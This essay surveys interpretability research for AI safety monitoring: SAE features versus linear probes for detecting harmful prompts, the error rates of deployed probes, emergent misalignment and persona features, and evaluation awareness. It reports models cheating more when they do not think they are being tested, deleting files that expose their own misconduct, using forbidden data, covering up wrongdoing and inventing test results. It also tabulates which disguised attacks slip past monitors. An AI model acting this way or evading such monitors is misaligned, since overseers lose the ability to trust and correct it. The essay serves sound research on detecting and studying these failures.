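Harmful content is easier to detect than deception because it appears in the text, where an expert can label it. A safety team can therefore collect thousands of labelled examples, add harmless requests that look similar, and test a detector on data it hasn't seen.

Causal use also matters less. A request for malware is harmful whether the model refuses it, complies or misunderstands it, so how the later layers use the information can't make the label wrong. A monitor needs only a reliable indicator of harm that is present in the request before the model processes it. Monosemanticity could still help. If a feature's second meaning causes false alarms and accidental correlations cause misses, a detector built from monosemantic features should outperform one fitted directly to the raw activations, especially on unfamiliar data.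 Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have tested this prediction.

### Whether cleaner features make better detectors

The first results for SAE latents were mildly encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise prompts about bioweapons. Some used raw activations, and others used each SAE latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The latents did as well as the raw activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but the raw activations had a small lead on a human-generated dataset. The gap was clearest on a test set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols. The latents reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, against 0.90 for the raw activations.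 The SAE had an advantage because most of its training data were about biology, and the researchers presented the work as preliminary.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding test, which was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing safety measures, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the two groups harder to tell apart, the researchers hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. A detector that reacted to alarming words would fail on these.

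The data included 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The last group came from different collections and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training data, such as listing synonyms for the words in a request.

A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents could fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE had been trained on too few chat conversations to learn the relevant concepts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

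Some of the missing performance was lost in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A linear probe trained on that reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. The information the SAE discarded was evidently useful mainly when the prompts changed.

This is close to the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They offer several explanations and guess that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The SAE may have learned those concepts badly, or missed some. It may also have latents for misleading patterns that are as clean as those for relevant ones, in which case training would not favor a classifier that uses the relevant ones.

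The study covers only one concept in one model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) makes a much broader comparison, using 113 classification datasets ranging from grammar to headline topics. The researchers simulated a practitioner who, for each dataset, trains every available kind of classifier, keeps the one that does best on validation data and scores it once on test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE classifiers among the options, so the difference between the two test scores measures what SAEs add.

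With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Some SAE classifiers scored best on the validation data but not on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAEs gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions, which resemble those a safety team faces when real cases are scarce.

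On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, SAE classifiers often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. For example, one latent looked like a clean feature for living rooms when judged only on English sentences, where it detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

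That result seems to conflict with the success of Anthropic's latents on Korean and Hebrew. Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents, so it may not have needed any one of them to be active in every language. Kantamneni and colleagues also question the 2024 study's comparison of latents with raw activations, because it pooled both by taking the highest value of each number over the whole prompt. That makes sense for latents, since each can stand for something. Individual numbers in a raw activation vector usually don't stand for anything on their own, and their separate maxima form a vector that may not match the activations at any token.

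Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Letting them pool over the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also pool, using a learned weight for each token. So more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing against weaker baselines.

One experiment did favour a latent. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not, and one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. A panel of three language models gave different labels to about 25% of CoLA's sentences. On those sentences, the latent matched the panel considerably more often than a classifier trained on the raw activations did. The latent's direction was learned without the labels, so it couldn't reflect their mistakes. A team with unreliable labels might therefore prefer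 a latent if it can find a good one.

The DeepMind team later concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its prediction about interpretable classifiers had been largely false. The two sets of experiments show that a team with good labels has little reason to replace an accurate probe with an SAE latent that has a clearer description. Neither set shows that monosemanticity is worthless, though Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features, if anyone could list them, might give only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe.

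### Shortcuts in the training data

Ordinary probes can also fail badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. One probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench but flagged 10.2% of the harmless instructions in another collection, so every flagged instruction scored higher than every harmful request. Moving the threshold wouldn't change that ranking. The probe's AUROC on these two collections is therefore at most about 0.90, and may be far lower.

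Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. In a follow-up on two of the collections, GPT-4o rephrased the same requests, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how people phrase harmful requests. They also reacted to particular words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

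The near-perfect probe for Gemma 2 9B was also a linear probe on activations, so linear probing can't be the problem in itself. The two studies used different layers and measures, but the most likely cause is the training data. Smith and colleagues included harmless prompts that contained harmful requests, and removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. In the other study, each training set combined one harmful collection with one harmless collection, so a probe could use any consistent difference between the two as a shortcut.

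These failures are the kind described in the argument about alarms, because the probes responded to something that accompanied harm. But monosemantic features don't prevent them. In Anthropic's bioweapons study, one of the latents that counted most strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions for formatting an academic publication. It was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The latent had a clear meaning, but the classifier still wrongly treated academic formatting as evidence that a prompt was harmless. A follow-up stress test confirmed that the classifier trained on raw activations had learned the same correlation.

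The researchers also could not fix the classifier just by deleting the latent. When they deleted it and retrained the classifier, scores fell on most of the test sets, apparently because several of them contained the same accidental pattern. A detector that relies on such a pattern can score well on a test set generated in the same way as its training set.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies that use probes as monitors have dealt with these weaknesses mostly through better data, better ways of combining token scores and a second check. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about bioweapons. They compared detectors only at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The best linear probes did about as well as a separate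 classifier 2% as large as the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

The probes also worked well as a first check before a more expensive classifier. If the probe costs $C_1$, the second classifier costs $C_2$ and the probe passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the cost per harmless prompt is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second classifier and sends it 5% of harmless prompts, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. In the experiments, this arrangement reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. However, part of the test data consisted of attacks designed to get past other classifiers. A probe might be easier to defeat when attackers target it directly, partly because it sits inside the model they are attacking.

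Paid testers did directly attack Anthropic's later system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for weapons information. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours. The system uses a probe as its first check and required 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. An otherwise similar system with a small language model as the first check required 27.8%. The version with the probe refused slightly more real traffic (0.050% against 0.036%), but testers found vulnerabilities in it less often.

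When Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier version of that probe alone, it was nearly as good at stopping known jailbreaks as a classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, which suggests that it responded partly to the subject as well as the harm. Combining its score with the classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two text-reading classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's errors. For a monitor of this kind, making different mistakes from the second check can matter more than responding to a single concept.

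Kramár and colleagues report the most detailed error rates, for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so it is not a single direction. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify each request.

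| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
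| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. By that measure, the probe performed nearly as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

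The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless question about cybersecurity as an ordinary prompt. It therefore responds somewhat to the subject of security, not only to attacks, so it isn't strictly monosemantic. Kramár and colleagues chose it for its error rates and didn't require evidence that Gemini uses the same information to decide what to write. The probe is still good enough to deploy, which contradicts the strong reading of the argument, that a detector needs both properties to serve as an alarm.

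The probe was "good enough" only in a modest sense, since it missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up gradually and over two fifths of those disguised as stories. Each of these monitors is one safeguard among several, and its operators can keep improving it with new examples. Another probe in the same study missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts when trained only on short ones, but 1.3% after training on long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, but nobody had to find a cleaner feature or learn how Gemini uses it.

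### Marks and Nanda on the negative results

Researchers disagree about what the poor results for SAEs show. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, discussed it publicly with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic.

Nanda thought SAEs should have done better if they had split the activations into a complete and crisp set of concepts. Marks objected that the experiments hadn't tested whether SAEs do this. He expected that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments instead tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for it had been fairly weak from the start.

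Nanda replied that he would have been content with SAEs that came close to the probe, but he thought the size of the gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or the SAEs were poor. He said he had also lost enthusiasm because SAEs had failed at several other practical tasks, had known defects such as feature absorption and low sensitivity, and had few successes, which seemed contrived or consisted mostly of discovering things.

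Marks and Nanda also drew different lessons from the probe's success. Marks thinks a probe isn't an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier, because nobody examines its direction or uses it to learn about the model. So when a probe beats an SAE at detecting harmful prompts, he thinks the main lesson is that the task needs less interpretability of any kind. Nanda had a more practical concern, that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, if they are to justify the effort researchers put into them.

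The weak reading of the argument about alarms, that monosemanticity is a reason to trust a detector more, depends partly on which view is right. If Nanda is right, the latents in these experiments weren't good examples of monosemantic features, and a cleaner dictionary might still produce better alarms. If Marks is right, even perfect features might not help a classifier that is merely restricted to a few of them, and the weak reading loses much of its support where labels are plentiful. We can't tell from the experiments which view is right, because nobody knows Gemma's true concepts. The strong reading fails under either view, since the ordinary probe worked.

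Marks described a test he would consider fair, in which people read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with a language model picking the latents most relevant to each task. This improved performance on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the datasets, far less than the classifiers had lost when the data changed.

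### What an interpretable feature still adds

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs by distinguishing two kinds of task. When someone already knows which concept to look for, a supervised method usually works better, partly because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. Google DeepMind's team similarly concluded that SAEs are good for finding unexpected concepts, but that building a dataset is better when the target is known.

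A safety team that trains a probe needs to find out what else, besides harm, distinguishes its harmful examples from its harmless ones. In an early version of the DeepMind study, one of the SAE latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that some of the harmless examples were questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and other differences before training the final probes. They acknowledge that this complicates their negative result, because an SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's success. Since the fault is in the data, a team can look for it using a smaller model that already has an SAE, even if the model it wants to monitor has none.

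Simpler methods can find some of the same faults. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it was also most active on punctuation. The SAE still has practical advantages because it can separate several faults that a single probe would mix together, and public databases already describe many latents.

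Interpretable features can also help explain an alarm, whereas a probe gives a reviewer only one number. Bricken and colleagues built small decision trees from their latents. Each step in a tree checks whether a particular latent is active, such as one that responds to mentions of dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than the team's other classifiers, but a reviewer could see which latents had led to each decision and disagree with it. A monitor could combine the two approaches by using an accurate probe to raise the alarm and latents to suggest why it was raised.

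Such explanations can mislead when a latent's description is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Monosemanticity therefore matters more for explaining alarms than for raising them, because a reviewer who relies on a wrong description may dismiss a correct alarm.

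The case for interpretable features is strongest when the necessary labels don't exist. Marks describes a classifier that must tell professors from nurses by their biographies, when every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe could learn gender instead of profession and still score perfectly on that data. Marks and his colleagues removed the parts of the model that seemed to represent gender and obtained a classifier that relied on profession, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed, but he maintains that other cases won't have such an easy alternative.

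His example of a harder case is a model that might be reporting either what it believes or what it thinks its user believes. If people can't tell which of these an answer reflects, they can't label it to train a probe. One commenter on the exchange doubted that this would happen often in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. For harmful content the commenter is probably right, because a team that notices a gap in its examples can usually write the missing ones. It is much harder to write realistic examples of a model hiding a goal.

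## Misalignment and evaluation awareness: features tested by intervention

Researchers can't easily write realistic examples of a model hiding a goal, but they can train a model to misbehave and compare its activations with those of the original. OpenAI did this to find features that cause broad misbehaviour. Anthropic compared an early version of a model with the finished one and found features related to being tested. Both companies then altered the features and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. These cases are the best evidence that features a model causally uses can help with safety work.

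### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice stayed aligned. The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts and a grader that checked for malicious intent to harm or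 control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a reward for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suspected that the training drew on a representation of misbehaviour the model already had. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in some of the retrained models' chains of thought.

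### OpenAI's persona latents

To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each latent's average strength had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. They found ten latents that strongly increased misalignment in the original model. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

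The second result is the more informative one, because the fine-tuned models were already misbehaving when the researchers steered them. But the researchers used the strongest steering that kept the answers coherent, which may be far from the change that fine-tuning had made. A more realistic test would undo exactly that change, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction with length 1:

$$x \leftarrow x - \Delta_i\, d_i$$

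If subtracting only the latent's increase removed the misalignment, that increase would account for it. If removing the misalignment took a much larger subtraction, the subtraction might be suppressing misbehaviour that came from somewhere else.

The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison before and after fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models almost back to their original behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

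### A villain and several sarcastic characters

The latent with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain. The latent was often active on words with no obvious connection to villainy, because it responded to the overall nature of a long passage.

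Such a latent may have a single but very broad meaning. A company that used it to check individual conversations would probably flag a novelist who had asked for a villain's monologue.

Many of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic advice and one for sarcasm in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm latents, and those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. No single latent produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

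So emergent misalignment doesn't correspond to one clean feature. But the toxic persona latent was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, which is enough to make it a useful indicator.

A latent chosen by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned may reflect the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed. It intervenes on those directions and, as a control, on random sets of the same number of directions. It also tests whether persona can be separated from writing style, because earlier work on activations had found the two entangled. If they are entangled in the toxic persona latent, a model that gives sound advice rudely could activate it.

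*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, instead of only making a villain more prominent. It proposes an experiment that would help to decide between the two: fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various personas as the original model did. If the model still became malicious, a shift towards the villain could happen without a general collapse. This matters for monitoring because a collapse might make the model unreliable in ways that have little to do with villains, which a villain latent could miss.

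### Warning before the behavioural tests

Wang and colleagues proposed using the persona latents as an early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in the behavioural test when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still 0%.

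This apparent early warning may be more about the training data than about the model. The models trained on 5% bad data showed no measurable misalignment, and only other models, trained on more bad data, misbehaved. The 5% models may have had a slight tendency to misbehave that 44 prompts couldn't reveal. Or the latent may have reflected the bad advice in their training without affecting their conduct, in which case it correctly flagged the dataset but was a false alarm about the model.

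After one model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts of the main behavioural test, but its toxic persona latent was more active. Other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Someone who relied only on the main test would have missed this.

The increase in the latent's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents by how much their activity rose in nine of the misaligned models. The latent's activity didn't rise in the same way in models trained on correct advice, which is more informative.

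This kind of alarm is used to check whole models rather than single responses, so false alarms are much less of a problem. If a company fine-tunes 200 models a year and the alarm wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the company will have about ten needless investigations. The same error rate on a million conversations would produce about 50,000. A broad latent that raises too many false alarms to be useful for checking conversations can therefore be good enough for checking models.

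Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, it was easy to reproduce and grade, and brief fine-tuning had caused it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But a team that doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect would have to recognise the important latents from their descriptions, because it would have nothing to measure while steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking latents by activity to find even fewer causes after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once.

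### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from a trait instead of a dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an automatic procedure extracts one from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is the difference in means between responses that have the trait and responses that don't:

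$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Steering with $v$ can strengthen or suppress the trait, even if fine-tuning introduced it by accident. Other researchers have extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of each of the Big Five personality dimensions, and found that combining them can control several traits at once.

A developer can measure how far a model's average activation has moved along $v$ during fine-tuning. This is almost the same as measuring the increase in a persona latent's activity, except that someone chose the direction in advance. The developer can run the same calculation on training data before using it. Suppose $v$ is a unit vector for malice. If the answers in a dataset average 6 along $v$, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 2, training on the dataset should push the model towards malice. The developer can also score each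 example separately and inspect those that score highest.

The vector contains whatever differs between the two groups of responses. If the malicious responses are also ruder and more theatrical, the vector will include those traits too. It will then give a high score to harmless dialogue for an exaggerated villain and a low score to dangerous medical advice that is polite and plausible. Screening can tolerate some false positives because a person can read the flagged examples. Missed examples are a bigger concern, since subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment in OpenAI's experiments than obviously incorrect advice did.

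Steering tests whether the vector can produce the trait, but screening depends on a different causal claim, that training on high-scoring data strengthens the trait. The direct test is to train three copies of the model, one on the full dataset, one without the flagged examples, and one with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed as a control.

### Why evaluation awareness makes good behaviour hard to read

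A model has evaluation awareness when it represents that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test that gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and concerns one environment, but it shows how much a model's conduct can depend on whether it takes a situation for a test.

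If a model recognises a share $q$ of the tests, and misbehaves at the rate $m_1$ when it does and $m_0$ when it doesn't, a tester will measure

$$m = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$$

If a model takes 90% of test cases to be tests ($q$), and misbehaves in 5% of those ($m_1$) and in 30% of the cases it takes to be real ($m_0$), the measured misbehavior rate is 7.5%. In real use, the model would misbehave four times as often if it took every situation there to be real. Adding a line to the prompt can raise $q$, but a line assuring the model that the situation is real might make it more suspicious. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested can lower $q$ without persuading the model of anything.

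### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and safety that Anthropic published with the model, describes such an experiment. Anthropic first looked for SAE latents that were more active on honeypots in the final model than in an early training snapshot. It picked four and labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On one set of honeypots, it measured activity only over the prompts, so the increase there couldn't have been caused by the model writing that it was being tested.

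Each of the four latents seems to have a fairly clear meaning of its own, and would be active on a news report about fraud, a novel, boilerplate text or a blog about AI. None of them means "this is a test", but together they might support the conclusion that a scenario is artificial.

Anthropic added six more latents, including one for living in a simulation or a dream. It also added four vectors, each made by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". It then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions at every token and counted misaligned actions.

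| Test | Said it was a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, direction suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model say much less often that it was being tested, but only some of the suppressions led to misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model normally refused, without mentioning a test, to delete files that would expose its own misconduct. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this to suggest that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the original refusal.

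The effect was larger in an earlier snapshot of the model, where some directions raised misbehaviour above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness partly explained why the model behaved better in tests after training, and that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons. Two latents that responded to harmful AI personas and to jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs became less active during training, which supports the second conclusion. The effect does not mean that the model was scheming, since, as Anthropic notes, recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

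In a separate experiment, an AI auditor put the model in 50 longer scenarios. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent made several kinds of concerning behaviour more common. In one case, the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", which it normally refused to do. The model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. No intervention made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

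### Damage, bundled directions and natural strength

The misbehaviour may instead occur because steering disturbs the model's activations and makes it reason less carefully. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud about the deletion, which is unusual for natural misbehaviour on these tests. Anthropic considered it possible that steering had degraded the model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports clear damage from similar experiments on open models. Steering towards evaluation awareness made the models mention it more often, but at some combinations of steering strength and layer, Qwen3-32B returned nothing.

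Anthropic's main defence is a control with ten random SAE latents. Steering away from these, at the same strength as the chosen latents, caused a smaller drop in the model's talk of being tested and led to no misaligned actions on the honeypots. Anthropic also excluded garbled responses. In the financial crimes test, suppressing the chosen directions produced no misbehaviour, so the steering evidently didn't make the model misaligned in general. The model that used the forbidden data wrote that it was violating the policy, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

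Ten random latents are too few to be conclusive. If one latent in ten could cause misbehaviour when suppressed, a random sample of ten would include none about 35% of the time. The control also matches only part of the experiment, because the four vectors made from sentence pairs had different lengths from the latents. A stronger control would use many more random directions, matched to each chosen direction by how much they lower the model's scores on unrelated tasks.

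The damage explanation is weaker for the persona latents. Steering the misaligned models away from these latents improved the models' behavior, with at most 10% of answers incoherent. In OpenAI's follow-up work, the best latents had effects well outside the range for random latents. Damage could still make a model's answers blander and therefore safer, so a test of ordinary ability would be useful there too.

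A direction might also combine two things. Let $e$ be a direction for evaluation awareness and $g$ one for ethical behaviour. If the direction that Anthropic suppressed was $e + g$, then subtracting it would have weakened the model's ethics directly, and the misbehaviour would not be evidence about the effect of awareness. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the latents' labels nor the sentence pairs refer to good or bad conduct. Monosemanticity matters more here than it does for an alarm, because a combined direction might still detect tests very well, but no one could use it to find out how awareness of a test affects behaviour.

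The strength of the steering wasn't realistic either. Anthropic adjusted it by trial and error to get the largest effects without badly degrading the model, and subtracted the latent's direction at every token, even where the latent was inactive. An SAE latent's activation can't fall below zero, so on many tokens the subtraction may have produced a state that never occurs naturally.

Anthropic therefore checked whether the four latents predicted behaviour without steering. It sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypots, because the final model mentioned the test too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activity distinguished aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but only weakly. Activity over the prompts alone predicted behaviour even more weakly.

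So at least some of these latents can change whether the model misbehaves, but they would be poor at detecting misbehaviour. This is possible because a latent can influence a decision that depends mostly on other things, just as a driver's tiredness contributes to accidents without predicting which journeys will end in one.

### Internal features in later system cards

Anthropic kept using internal features in its later safety assessments. In Claude Opus 4.5, it again suppressed representations of evaluation awareness and also monitored features while the model deceived users by omission. It found that the model's internal representations conflated role-play with deception, the same lack of specificity found in lie-detection probes.

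The closest example to a live alarm is Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and checked them for SAE latents related to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. This is monitoring in the ordinary sense, because the latents could flag a transcript that no one had yet suspected. But the pipeline covered only a sample of training transcripts, and it didn't stop a response while the model was writing it.

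*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, reports that latents for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. In one of these episodes, latents for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model exploited a trick it called "sneaky". These examples are good evidence that the latents can respond to a model's own conduct, but poor evidence of specificity, because a model honestly repairing a security flaw might activate the vulnerability latent just as strongly.

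By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It explains the activation at one token in ordinary language, so nobody has to choose a latent in advance. An AI investigator used it to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its written output. In one coding session, the model wrote that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run anything. According to the explanations of the activations at those words, the model had never run the test and was inventing the result.

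Operators would want to catch false reports of this kind, but the investigator mostly examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the tool helped explain flagged behaviour rather than detect it. Anthropic also describes no experiment that changed the model's representation of the missing test, so the explanation shows only that the information was decodable.

The same investigation found that a model can behave well or badly when it is aware of a test. In some transcripts the model represented the situation as an evaluation, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. A safety team therefore can't use a monitor that detects awareness to determine whether the model is behaving better or worse than it would in real use.

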